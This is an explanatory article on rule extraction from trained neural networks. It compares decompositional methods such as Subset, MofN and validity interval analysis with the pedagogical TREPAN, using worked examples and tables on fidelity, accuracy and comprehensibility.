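# Extracting Rules from Trained Neural Networks: Fidelity versus Comprehensibility

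## What is rule extraction, and how is an extracted rule set judged?

Rule extraction converts a trained neural network into a description that a person can read, most often a list of if-then rules or a decision tree. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting many numbers, and a reader can hardly tell from those numbers why the network classifies one patient as "disease" and another as "healthy". Researchers have worked on rule extraction since the late 1980s. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces it to Gallant's connectionist expert systems, which used a neural network as their knowledge base and needed some way to explain their inferences. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviewed 89 papers and counted 81 distinct methods, mostly suited to networks with few layers. Many of the papers date from the 1990s. Interest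 then declined until deep networks made the problem pressing again.

Learning readable rules directly from the data, without a network, is sensible on many problems, but networks predict better on some. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) tested networks and C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees, on records of heart patients. The networks classified 84.5% of unseen patients correctly, compared with 74.6% for C4.5. Someone who wants the better predictions has a reason to extract rules from the network if they also want to check how it arrives at them or learn something about heart disease from it.

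### What a trained network computes

A feedforward network passes numbers in one direction through layers of simple units. The first layer holds the inputs, such as a patient's age and cholesterol level, and the last layer gives the output. The units in between are the hidden units. Every hidden or output unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias:

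s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

An activation function then turns s into the unit's value. The simplest is a threshold, which gives 1 if s is above zero and 0 otherwise. Networks of the 1990s mostly used the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), a smoothed threshold. Many modern networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which gives s if s is positive and 0 otherwise. Training sets the weights and biases so that the outputs come close to the correct answers in the training data. In classification, a decision procedure turns the output values into a class, for instance by picking the output unit with the largest value.

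Craven illustrates rule extraction on the smallest possible case, a single threshold unit with five yes/no inputs. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is −9. Three rules describe when the unit gives 1:

- IF x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ THEN 1
- IF x₁ AND x₂ AND NOT x₅ THEN 1
- IF x₁ AND x₃ AND NOT x₅ THEN 1

The second rule requires x₁ and x₂ to be on and x₅ to be off, which gives a sum of 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, above zero. Turning x₃ on can only raise the sum, and x₄ has a weight of zero, so the unit gives 1 whatever those two inputs are. Without the condition on x₅, the sum could fall to −3 and the rule would fail. Together the rules cover 8 of the 32 possible inputs, and the other 24 get the default class, 0.

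Any network whose inputs take a finite number of values has an exact description of this kind, because there are only finitely many possible inputs. That description may be long, however, because a network with hidden units may have thousands of weights, and the effect of one input can depend on the values of several others. Examining individual hidden units seldom helps. Craven points out that a feature meaningful to a doctor often corresponds to a pattern across many hidden units, each of which also contributes to other patterns.

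### Rules and trees

A rule is a conjunction of conditions followed by a conclusion. Each condition tests one input variable, such as "x₁ is on" or "age above 40". A rule set is a collection of rules that gives an output for every input, usually with the help of a default class. For a single class, a plain rule set amounts to an OR of ANDs, known as disjunctive normal form (DNF).

Some richer rule languages allow M-of-N conditions, which hold when at least M of N listed conditions hold. The three rules in Craven's example above are equivalent to a single rule with such a condition: IF x₁ AND at least 2 of {x₂, x₃, NOT x₅} THEN 1.

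A decision tree arranges conditions in a branching order. Suppose the first node of a small tree holds the condition "cholesterol above 200". If it fails, the tree gives "healthy". If it holds, a second node holds the condition "age above 50", which leads to "disease" when it is true and "healthy" when it is false. To classify a patient, one starts at the top and follows the branches down to a leaf. Each path from top to leaf converts into one rule, and *C4.5*-style rule generation starts in just this way, as *Understanding the data* sets out. The small tree yields three:

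- IF cholesterol is not above 200 THEN healthy
- IF cholesterol is above 200 AND age is not above 50 THEN healthy
- IF cholesterol is above 200 AND age is above 50 THEN disease

The tree has two internal nodes, but the rules contain five conditions because every path through the right-hand branch repeats the cholesterol test. The same classifier can therefore seem simpler or more complex depending on whether we count nodes or conditions. Craven stresses that trees have the practical advantage of assigning a class to every possible input. A method that collects rules one at a time has to find out which inputs it has not yet covered, and this gets harder as the rules accumulate.

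### Fidelity and accuracy

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), Craven and Shavlik defined rule extraction as the task of using a trained network and its training data to produce a description that is "comprehensible, yet classifies instances in the same way as the network". Craven's thesis of the same year is slightly less strict, requiring only a close approximation of the network's behaviour.

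Fidelity measures how close. Write N(x) for the class the network gives to an input x, R(x) for the class the rules give, and X for the collection of inputs on which someone compares them. Then:

fidelity = (number of inputs in X with R(x) = N(x)) ÷ (number of inputs in X)

Accuracy is defined the same way, but with the correct answer in place of N(x). A made-up example with ten inputs shows how much the two can differ.

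| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rules | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The network is right on seven inputs. The rules match it everywhere except on input 4, so their fidelity is 90%. Their accuracy is only 60%, because they reproduce all three of the network's mistakes and add one of their own. Had they departed from the network on input 10 instead, fidelity would still have been 90% and accuracy would have risen to 80%. In general the accuracy of the rules can differ from the accuracy of the network by no more than the share of inputs on which the two disagree. Rules with perfect fidelity to a mediocre network are mediocre classifiers, which is what one wants if the point is to find out what the network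 does. (Zhou goes further and argues that fidelity and accuracy serve different goals.)

A fidelity figure also depends on X, so it means little until one knows where the inputs came from. Suppose someone deletes the third rule from Craven's example. The shortened rule set disagrees with the unit on only two of the 32 possible inputs, those with x₁ and x₃ on and x₂ and x₅ off, so its fidelity over all inputs is about 94%. With the same unit and rules, fidelity falls to 87.5% if x₂ is always off and the remaining combinations are equally common, and to zero if the population contains only the two inputs on which they disagree.

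Craven measures fidelity on test examples held back from extraction and drawn from the real data distribution. Holding them back keeps the estimate unbiased, and using real data weights each kind of input by how often it occurs. This is a reasonable default, and most of the literature follows it. However, a rule set with 95% fidelity on one hospital's records may have lower fidelity for patients unlike those in the records.

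Rare classes cause a related problem. A rule set with no rules, only the default class 0, agrees with Craven's unit on 24 of 32 inputs, a fidelity of 75%. If a network gave class 1 to only one input in a hundred, the same empty rule set would reach 99%. For such cases, *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) proposes a version of fidelity based on the F-score, which combines the share of the rules' class-1 outputs that match the network's with the share of the network's class-1 outputs that the rules reproduce. The empty rule set scores zero because it reproduces none of the network's class-1 outputs.

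### The 1995 criteria

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). Its taxonomy classifies methods by the form of their rules, how far they examine the network's internals, whether they require a special architecture or training procedure, how much computation they need, and how good the resulting rules are. The four criteria for rule quality are accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Nearly a decade later, Zhou still called this the prevailing framework.

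Consistency, the least familiar of the four criteria, means that rules extracted after different training sessions give the same classes to the test examples. Two sessions on the same data can produce different weights because training usually starts from random values. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) applies this definition to decision trees from several sessions. Rule sets that agree on classes can still be worded differently. One might mention cholesterol where another mentions blood pressure, and if the two quantities rise and fall together, the outputs could match on nearly every patient, but a doctor who saw both sets would still be puzzled. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction* treats similarity of wording as a separate property, and its authors knew of no settled way to measure it for rules and trees.

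*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) calls a set of rules "consistent" if at least one network could obey all of them, which is a logical property unrelated to repeated training. "Completeness" also has more than one meaning. El Mekkaoui and colleagues use it for the share of inputs that the rules cover, while *Checking extracted rules* mentions it as another name for fidelity.

The best-known part of the taxonomy classifies methods by how much they use the network's internal structure. Decompositional methods extract rules for individual units and then combine them into rules that run from inputs to outputs. Applied to Craven's unit, such a method would start from the weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and search for combinations that push the sum above zero. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box. Such a method would feed the unit various inputs, record its outputs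 and learn rules from the record. This produces a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to reproduce the outputs of a more complex one. The approach works equally well on classifiers that are not neural networks. Eclectic methods mix the two. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) quotes the 1995 definition, in which eclectic methods use knowledge of the architecture or weights "to complement a symbolic learning algorithm".

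The boundaries between these categories are not firm. Thrun's validity interval analysis tests a rule by working out which ranges of unit values are compatible with it. Zhou classifies this method as pedagogical, while El Mekkaoui and colleagues classify it as eclectic. Craven's thesis uses different terms, calling methods "global" if they relate outputs directly to inputs and "local" if they go unit by unit. This can confuse modern readers, because a "local" explanation now usually means an explanation of one particular prediction.

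### Why papers count rules

Comprehensibility is how well people can follow and use a description. The obvious way to measure it is to test how well people do with the description, but few papers on extraction methods do this. Craven and Shavlik call the comprehensibility of a tree "problematic to measure" and instead count its internal nodes and the symbols in its tests, with an M-of-N test counting as N symbols. In his thesis, Craven defends this by arguing that, other things being equal, a simpler description in a given language is better than a complex one, and he cites psychological work on people's preference for simple concepts.

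This defence seems right for comparing two ordinary decision trees, but it is weaker for comparing rule sets in different languages, which differ in more than size. Craven's unit takes nine conditions to express as three plain rules, but only four symbols as one rule with an M-of-N condition. The second version is shorter, but a reader has to keep a running tally to apply it. Only experiments with human readers can show whether the shorter rule is worth that extra effort, because the count doesn't measure it.

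Researchers still count rules and conditions because counting is easy and exactly repeatable, and because a program can do it while searching for rules. This practice has changed little in thirty years. *CORTEX* (2025) evaluates its rules by their number and average length, and describes the evaluation as objective because it involves no human intervention. On a credit dataset, its method produces an average of 12 rules with about four conditions each. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) extracts rules from a type of network that classifies items partly by their links to other items. On Cora, a standard collection of scientific papers linked by citations, its method reaches 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules, while an earlier method reaches 78.6% with 318. On PubMed, a second citation dataset, its method reaches 99.9% with 31 rules, while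 the earlier method reaches 69.7% with 153.

Those comparisons show that a better method can produce a rule set that is both more faithful and smaller. They do not establish whether anyone could use 77 rules. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* treats a rule set as parsimonious if it is "small enough", but gives no number.

For a given extraction method, fidelity and comprehensibility tend to conflict. Craven found that larger trees could sometimes follow a network more closely and that smaller ones were easier to read. For his five-input unit, a table with one row for each of the 32 possible input combinations has perfect fidelity, but the same kind of table for 50 yes/no inputs would need more than a quadrillion rows. A default class alone is the shortest possible description, but it is wrong whenever the unit outputs 1. The three rules are both exact and short, but they describe a single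 unit with no hidden layer, so they don't show when a description of a larger network can score well on both measures.

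## How are rules read off a network's weights?

The earliest extraction methods are mostly decompositional. For each hidden or output unit, they look for combinations of inputs that are enough to switch it on, and write each combination as a rule. Substituting the rules into one another leaves rules expressed only in terms of the network's inputs. Craven gives an example in which the output unit is on if any of three hidden units is on. The first hidden unit is on if x₁ and x₂ are on, the second if x₂, x₃ and x₄ are on, and the third if x₅ is on. After substitution, the output unit is on if (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄) OR x₅.

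### Searching for inputs that are enough

Consider a unit with five yes/no inputs whose weights are 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.9. Its threshold is 5 (a bias of −5), so it switches on when the weights of the active inputs add up to more than 5. A search can start with single inputs and work upwards. No single input is enough, since the largest weight is 2.1. No pair is enough either, because the best pair reaches 4.1. But even the weakest three inputs reach 5.9, so any three will do. There are ten ways to choose three inputs from five, and each becomes a rule:

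- IF x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ THEN 1
- IF x₁ AND x₂ AND x₄ THEN 1
- and eight more of the same kind.

Larger sets of inputs are also enough to activate the unit, but the search discards them because each contains a sufficient set of three. The ten remaining rules have 30 conditions in total and match the unit's output on all 32 possible input combinations. A single rule with an M-of-N condition also matches it on all 32: IF at least 3 of {x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅} THEN 1.

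Saito and Nakano used a similar search in 1988 on a medical diagnosis network, but they tested combinations on the whole network instead of on each unit. Fu introduced KT, which finds rules both for and against a conclusion, in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (1991), and tried it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. Towell and Shavlik wrote their own version, Subset, as a baseline for a better method in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993).

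Subset handles negative weights in a second stage. Craven's unit from the previous section has weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a threshold of 9. The first stage uses only the positive weights and finds that x₁ with either x₂ or x₃ is enough to exceed the threshold. The second stage adds NOT x₅ to both rules, because x₅ would bring either sum below 9. Only the rule with x₁, x₂ and x₃ all on doesn't need that condition, because its sum is still 10 when x₅ is on.

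The search is hard because each of n inputs can appear in a rule as "on", appear as "off", or be absent, which makes 3ⁿ candidate rules. An input with a positive weight can only help to switch the unit on, so it need not be tried as "off", and the reverse holds for negative weights. According to *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020), KT uses this fact to cut the search to 2ⁿ. For 20 inputs, that is about a million candidates instead of 3.5 billion, but every further input doubles the number. Trying the largest weights first saves more work. In the five-input unit, the largest weight, 2.1, is not enough alone, so no other single input can be. Even so, the search remains exponential, according to an analysis by Sethi and Yoo that Craven cites. A better search also can't help when the unit needs a long list of rules. If a unit had 20 equal weights and any ten active inputs were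 enough to switch it on, it would need 184,756 plain rules.

Researchers therefore limited the search. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 output units. Towell and Shavlik warned that the method "may drown researchers in a sea of rules". A limit on conditions also excludes rules that need many of them. In one of Towell and Shavlik's problems, the lowest safe limit could have required examining more than 100,000 sets, so they capped the number of rules per unit instead.

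Limiting the number of conditions in a rule could even make Saito and Nakano's rules wrong. They tested a candidate rule by running the network twice, once with only the rule's positive inputs on and once with its negated inputs on as well. If the network gave the class the first time but not the second, they accepted the rule. Suppose the class requires x₁ to be on and x₂, x₃ and x₄ to be off, but rules are limited to two negated conditions. As Craven points out, the test may then accept "x₁ AND NOT x₂ AND NOT x₃", which fails whenever x₄ is on.

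Reading rules off unit by unit also requires each unit to be almost fully on or off. Yes/no inputs meet this condition, but a logistic hidden unit can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose the inputs to the five-input unit are themselves hidden units, the three with weight 2.0 have the value 0.8, and the other two are at 0. If we round the values, three inputs are on and a rule applies. But the actual sum is 4.8, so the unit stays below its threshold. Towell and Shavlik considered the assumption mild because one can make the logistic curve steeper. Craven objects that hidden units in trained networks often take intermediate values. According to *NN2Rules* (2022), existing decompositional methods still assume a single hidden layer of nearly on/off units. ReLU units fit the assumption worse, since their values have no upper limit.

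### Grouping similar weights

Towell and Shavlik noticed that the rules from Subset often amounted to M-of-N conditions written out at length. Their MofN algorithm looks for those conditions directly. It groups inputs with similar weights and treats them as interchangeable, so only the number of active inputs in each group matters.

An earlier paper, Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, works through a unit with seven inputs, A to G, and a threshold of 10.9. A, C and F have weights close to 6.1, and the other four have weights close to 1.1. The algorithm has six steps:

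1. Group similar weights. The algorithm keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other, which here leaves two groups.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group, 6.1 or 1.1.
3. Drop groups that do not matter. The four small weights add up to 4.4. Together with one large weight they reach 10.5, which is not enough, and two large weights reach 12.2 without them. The small weights can never change the outcome, so the algorithm removes them.
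4. Refit the biases by further training with the weights held fixed, since the earlier steps may have changed when a unit switches on. This unit needs no correction.
5. Write the unit as a rule: IF 6.1 × (number of A, C and F that are on) > 10.9 THEN 1.
6. Simplify where possible: IF at least 2 of {A, C, F} THEN 1.

For the unit with weights from 1.9 to 2.1, the algorithm forms a single group with an average weight of 2.0. Three active inputs add up to 6 and two add up to 4, so the algorithm finds the 3-of-5 rule without searching through subsets. Towell and Shavlik estimate that its running time grows roughly as the cube of the number of links per unit, while Subset's grows exponentially.

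Units with several groups produce more complicated rules. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit with a threshold of 10, four inputs of weight 5.1 and three of weight 3.5. It needs three rules: at least two of the four heavier inputs, or one heavier and two lighter inputs, or all three lighter ones. If simplification would produce more than five rules, the algorithm keeps the weighted sum, which is a shorter version of the unit's original calculation.

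In the third step, when arithmetic alone cannot show that a group is irrelevant, the algorithm removes it if no training example needs it. Other inputs might need that group, so the rules can follow the network closely on data like the training examples but depart from it elsewhere.

### The DNA experiments

Towell and Shavlik tested both algorithms on two problems from molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, short DNA sequences that initiate the expression of a gene, in a set of 106 sequences, half of which were promoters. The second was to find splice junctions, the boundaries of the stretches of DNA that a cell removes when it makes a protein. The splice-junction set had 1,000 examples in three classes.

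Both problems came with rules from the biological literature, but these rules classified examples poorly. The promoter rules recognised no promoters, so they were right on 50% of the examples, while the splice-junction rules were right on 61%. Towell and Shavlik turned these rules into networks with a program called KBANN. It creates a unit for each conclusion in the rules and gives large weights to the links that represent that conclusion's conditions. It also adds links with small weights so that training can bring in other inputs. After training, they extracted rules from the corrected networks.

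They measured fidelity on the training examples, with these results:

| Problem | Algorithm | Fidelity | Agreement where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | Subset | 87% | 24% |
| Promoters | MofN | 99% | 10% |
| Splice junctions | Subset | 86% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | MofN | 93% | 31% |

MofN has the higher fidelity on both problems, but its rules reproduce few of the network's mistakes. Overall fidelity is still high because the networks made few mistakes on their training examples. Leaving out those mistakes may help someone who wants to use the rules as a classifier, but even at 99% fidelity, the rules would reveal little about where the network goes wrong. Towell and Shavlik did not report fidelity on held-out examples, so it is unclear how well the rules matched the network on new sequences.

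They measured accuracy on held-out examples, using ten repetitions of tenfold cross-validation. On promoters, the MofN rules were about as accurate as the network and significantly more accurate than rules from Subset, from C4.5 and from two programs that started from the same biological rules but didn't use a network. On splice junctions, MofN, C4.5 and the network did not differ significantly in accuracy, and Subset was much less accurate.

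In some tests, the MofN rules were slightly more accurate than the networks they came from. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to overfitting. They argue that a network fits chance patterns in its training data through many small weights, which extraction removes. Their best evidence is that the rules' advantage in the promoter tests disappeared when they changed the training procedure to reduce overfitting.

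The two algorithms' rule sets differed most in size. Subset produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. The MofN sets had fewer rules than the original biological rule sets and about as many conditions. These counts are from before the final simplification, which can turn one rule into several. A set that MofN extracted from one promoter network has nine rules, five of which are still weighted sums. One applies when 3.8 times the number of matches to one DNA pattern, plus 3.0 times the matches to a second, minus 3.0 times the matches to a third, exceeds 10. Towell and Shavlik call these rules "somewhat murky", though far easier to follow than the network's 3,000 links.

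The researchers did learn something about the biology from the extracted rules. Both algorithms dropped a group of the original rules about the twist of the DNA helix, as did one of the programs that worked without a network. The extracted rules also allowed partial matches at the two binding sites where the original rules had required every letter to match.

### How much depended on the prior rules

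MofN had an unusually convenient network to work with because KBANN had built it from biological rules. KBANN had set the initial weights to a few standard values, so they were still fairly well clustered after training. It had also given the hidden units meanings, such as "the binding site near position −35 is present", which became the names in the extracted rules. Those names are accurate only if training does not change what a unit responds to, and Towell and Shavlik found that the meanings were usually stable. They also stated that MofN required a network built from rules, and that randomly configured networks violate its assumptions.

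A poor starting rule set could also keep a network from learning. In an artificial problem with 432 possible examples, the correct answer was 1 when exactly two of six conditions held. Expressing this takes 15 plain rules, each a conjunction of six conditions, or one rule with two M-of-N conditions. Towell and Shavlik built networks from 15 faulty versions of the rule. Seven of these networks never learned their training data, although an ordinary network with random starting weights reliably learned the problem from 47% of the examples. In the remaining cases, whenever MofN classified every example correctly, it recovered the correct rule.

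Later evidence on ordinary networks is mixed. According to Craven, Towell's own thesis reported that MofN did not extract small, accurate rule sets from them. Craven tried to fix this by changing the training to pull each unit's weights into clusters. On held-out promoter data, the resulting rules had 89.3% fidelity and 88.9% accuracy, compared with 92.1% accuracy for the networks. The rule set had about eight rules and roughly 120 conditions. On NETtalk, an English pronunciation task, fidelity was 91.5%, but the roughly 17 rules contained more than 600 conditions.

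The special training made little difference to accuracy, which surprised Craven. On the promoter task, rules from networks trained without it were essentially as good and as short. On NETtalk, they were equally accurate but had about 108 more conditions. MofN can therefore run on ordinary networks with moderate fidelity, at least on these two tasks. The prior rules seem to have mattered more for comprehensibility, because a biologist learns much less from a rule about "hidden unit 7" than from one about a known binding site.

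### Proving a rule with intervals

In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995), Thrun aimed to prove rules correct for the network as a whole, without assuming that hidden units are switches or have meanings. The method, validity interval analysis, gives every unit an interval within which its value must lie, then narrows the intervals as far as the weights allow. To prove a rule, one assumes that its conditions hold but the network gives a different class. If the intervals then contradict each other, no such input exists and the rule is correct for every input it covers.

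Suppose the earlier unit, with weights 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.9, now has a logistic output that counts as class 1 above 0.5. To prove that setting x₁, x₂ and x₃ to 1 is enough for class 1, we fix them at 1, let the other two inputs range from 0 to 1, and assume the output is 0.5 or less. The weighted sum must then be at most 5. But the three fixed inputs already contribute 6.1, and the other two can't lower the sum, so the assumption is false and the rule holds.

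Fixing only x₁ and x₂ produces no contradiction, because they contribute just 4.1. But the assumption that the sum stays at or below 5 limits the other inputs' total contribution to 0.9, so x₃ and x₄ cannot exceed 0.45 and x₅ cannot exceed about 0.47. If those inputs are hidden units, the narrower intervals also restrict the layer before them.

In a larger network, Thrun finds the bounds by linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. An activation function such as the logistic always rises with its input, so an interval for a unit's value gives an interval for the weighted sum of its inputs. The procedure passes forwards and backwards through the layers until the intervals stop shrinking or contradict each other.

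Unlike an earlier method by Gallant, which carried intervals only forwards, this method also carries them backwards. Suppose that one hidden unit is near 1 only when x is on, another is near 1 only when x is off, and the output is active only when both are near 1. A forward pass finds that each hidden unit can range from 0 to 1, so it cannot rule out both being high at once. A backward pass from an active output finds that x would have to be both on and off, which is a contradiction.

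Thrun's method is sound but can miss correct rules. It analyzes one layer of weights at a time and records the range of values each hidden unit can take, but not which values can occur together. It may therefore fail to confirm a general rule and produce a narrower one instead. Each proof also requires many runs of linear programming.

### Why proof did not bring short rule sets

Thrun tested the method on a network that had learned how the joint angles of a robot arm determine the position of its tip. The rules had to distinguish safe configurations from those in which the arm would hit the table. Thrun started each rule from a random configuration that no earlier rule covered, then widened the permitted range of each joint as long as the method could still prove the rule. Some of the rules were very simple. One, which covered 17.1% of all configurations, classified the arm as safe whenever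 the second joint was at or below 90.5° and the third at or below 27.3°, regardless of the other three joints' angles.

Such rules soon ran out:

| Number of rules | Share of configurations covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

All 10,000 rules are correct for the network, but together they leave almost a sixth of the configurations uncovered. (Thrun also writes that 11 rules cover more than half of the space on average, which does not fit the table.)

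The difficulty arises because each rule gives a separate range for each joint, and so describes a box, while the boundary between safe and unsafe is curved. Suppose a network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and gives class 1 whenever x₁ + x₂ < 1, which is a triangular region. One box, x₁ < 0.5 AND x₂ < 0.5, covers half of the triangle. Nine boxes can cover 90% and 99 boxes can cover 99%, but no finite number covers all of it. The rules for the robot arm, which has five joints, likewise became smaller and more specific near the boundary.

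A richer rule language, one that allowed linear conditions, could describe the triangle completely with "x₁ + x₂ < 1". Thrun's method can prove rules with such conditions, as well as M-of-N rules, but someone has to propose them first. Thrun doubted that every complex network has an accurate and compact set of rules, whatever the language, and suggested that complex networks may be "their own best description".

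## How does TREPAN describe a network by asking it questions?

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in 1996, gives up the proofs that Thrun wanted and aims for a short description that is usually right. It is a pedagogical method that grows a decision tree from the network's answers, so it doesn't depend on how the network was built or trained. (According to Craven, the name also stands for "Trees parroting networks".)

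### Growing a tree from queries

C4.5 and similar programs choose a condition for the top node, use it to split the training examples into two groups, and repeat the process within each group. Each split leaves fewer examples for choosing the next condition. One of Craven and Shavlik's datasets has 303 heart patients, of whom about 273 are available for training at a time. After four even splits, only about 17 patients remain at each node, and a condition that separates 17 patients well may do so by chance.

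TREPAN doesn't have this problem because the network can classify any input. Craven and Shavlik call the network an oracle for this reason. The algorithm first replaces the correct classes in the training data with the network's predictions, including its mistakes. At each node, it then generates artificial inputs until it has enough to choose a condition, and uses the network to classify them. These inputs must satisfy every condition on the path to the node. If patients reach a node only when their cholesterol is above 200 and their age is above 50, TREPAN draws values in those ranges. It draws every other variable at random from that variable's distribution in the training data.

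The order in which most tree programs expand their nodes makes no difference to the result. It matters for TREPAN because the user limits the size of the tree, so the algorithm should spend its nodes where they help most. It always expands the node with the highest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. Suppose a small tree has three leaves:

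| Leaf | Reach | Fidelity | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The tree disagrees with the network on 14% of inputs, the sum of the last column. Leaf C agrees with the network only half the time, but TREPAN splits leaf B first because a perfect split there would remove six percentage points of disagreement, compared with five at C.

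The nodes can use M-of-N conditions, which TREPAN finds by hill climbing, a search that makes one small improvement at a time and stops when no further change helps. It starts from the single condition that best separates the network's classes. At each step it adds another condition to the list and either keeps M the same or raises it by one. Suppose the network gives class 1 when at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are on. The search can start with x₁, move to "at least 2 of {x₁, x₂}", and then reach "at least 2 of {x₁, x₂, x₃}", which separates the classes perfectly. This is much faster than trying every list, but it can miss the best one. TREPAN also doesn't let the same variable appear in two M-of-N conditions on one path, since it might be very hard to find artificial inputs that satisfy both.

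Two rules stop the tree's growth. The first makes a node a leaf once there is high statistical confidence that nearly all inputs reaching it get the same class. Craven and Shavlik required 95% confidence that at least 95% of them do. By the formula in Craven's thesis, this takes about 52 inputs that all get the same class. A leaf can therefore contain some exceptions. The second rule caps the number of internal nodes, and the user sets the cap according to how large a tree they are willing to read.

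### The 1996 experiment

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four two-class problems. Besides the heart data, they used 468 DNA sequences that might be promoters, 20,000 DNA sequences that might code for proteins, and the voting records of 435 members of the US Congress, from which the network had to predict each member's party. The networks had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 units. TREPAN considered at least 1,000 inputs, real and artificial together, before choosing each condition, and could use at most 15 internal nodes. The results are averages over test examples held back from training:

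| Dataset | Fidelity | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN nodes (symbols) | C4.5 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 11.8 (20.8) | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 9.2 (23.8) | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 10.0 (36.0) | 155.0 |
| Voting | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 11.2 (20.8) | 20.1 |

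(C4.5 has one symbol per node. Its accuracy on the heart data is lower here than the 74.6% in Craven's thesis, which repeated the experiment with some changes.)

The most impressive result is on the protein-coding problem, where TREPAN's tree had 10 nodes to C4.5's 155 and was still more accurate. The richer rule language can't explain this alone, because Craven and Shavlik also ran ID2-of-3, which learns trees with M-of-N conditions directly from the data. Its protein-coding trees had 66 nodes and 455 symbols, and were less accurate than TREPAN's. On these problems, someone who wants a small and accurate tree does better to train a network first and extract the tree from it. The size comparison is a little unfair to C4.5 and ID2-of-3, however, because they had no size cap and chose how much to prune by accuracy. A 10-node tree from C4.5 might have been only slightly worse than its 155-node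 tree.

Craven and Shavlik concluded that their trees closely approximated the networks and were as comprehensible as ordinary decision trees. How close the approximation seems depends on the baseline. On protein coding, C4.5 misclassified 9.7% of examples and the network 5.9%, so they disagreed on at most 15.6%. The C4.5 tree, built without any access to the network, therefore agreed with it at least 84.4% of the time, simply because both were usually right. TREPAN's fidelity of 92.4% looks less striking next to that figure.

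The published figures also show how many of the network's mistakes the trees reproduced. With two classes, whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. On promoters they disagreed on 14.3% of examples, and the network was 3 points more accurate overall. So the network was right and the tree wrong on about 8.7% of examples, and the reverse held on about 5.7%. The network made mistakes on 9.4% of examples, so the tree repeated only about 40% of those mistakes. The same calculation gives about 58% for protein coding, 83% for voting and 90% for heart disease. The heart and voting trees would therefore be fairly useful for studying the network's errors, while the promoter tree would leave out most of them.

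### Fidelity and size

The 15-node cap partly decides the tradeoff between fidelity and comprehensibility before the tree is built. If a network is too complicated to describe in 15 nodes, the tree stays small and has lower fidelity. Craven and Shavlik acknowledge that describing some networks with high fidelity may require very large trees.

In his thesis, Craven raised the cap to 31 nodes and the minimum sample to 10,000 inputs per node. He also improved the search for M-of-N conditions by keeping the two best candidates at each step instead of one. As each tree grew, he measured its fidelity on a separate set of examples, and he kept the version that scored highest. He added two tasks, predicting the stress of each letter (part of NETtalk) and diagnosing faults in telephone lines. For the telephone task, TREPAN described ensembles of 20 networks that determined the answer jointly.

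| Dataset | Fidelity | Internal nodes | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 96.0% | 10.7 | 24.4 |
| Promoters | 89.1% | 11.7 | 105.5 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 9.0 | 70.5 |
| Voting | 96.8% | 11.5 | 29.7 |
| NETtalk | 91.0% | 26.2 | 68.8 |
| Telephone | 89.3% | 9.5 | 26.3 |

Fidelity rose by 0.9 to 3.4 points on all four original datasets. The number of nodes barely changed, but the nodes themselves became more complex, which the cap does not prevent. The number of symbols almost doubled on protein coding and more than quadrupled on promoters.

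A tree with few nodes can still be hard to understand. One of Craven's protein-coding trees has only two. The first tests whether at least 11 of 13 statements about three-letter DNA "words" are true, such as "TAT is present" or "CCC is absent", and the second tests whether at least 14 of another 28 are true. Written as plain rules, the second condition alone would take 40,116,600 conjunctions. A reader could apply the tree to one sequence by counting, but would struggle to say what coding sequences have in common. The first list includes the absence of TAA, TAG and TGA, the three words that mark the end of a protein, which a biologist would recognise as sensible. But because two of the 13 statements may be false, a sequence can contain two of these words and still pass the first test.

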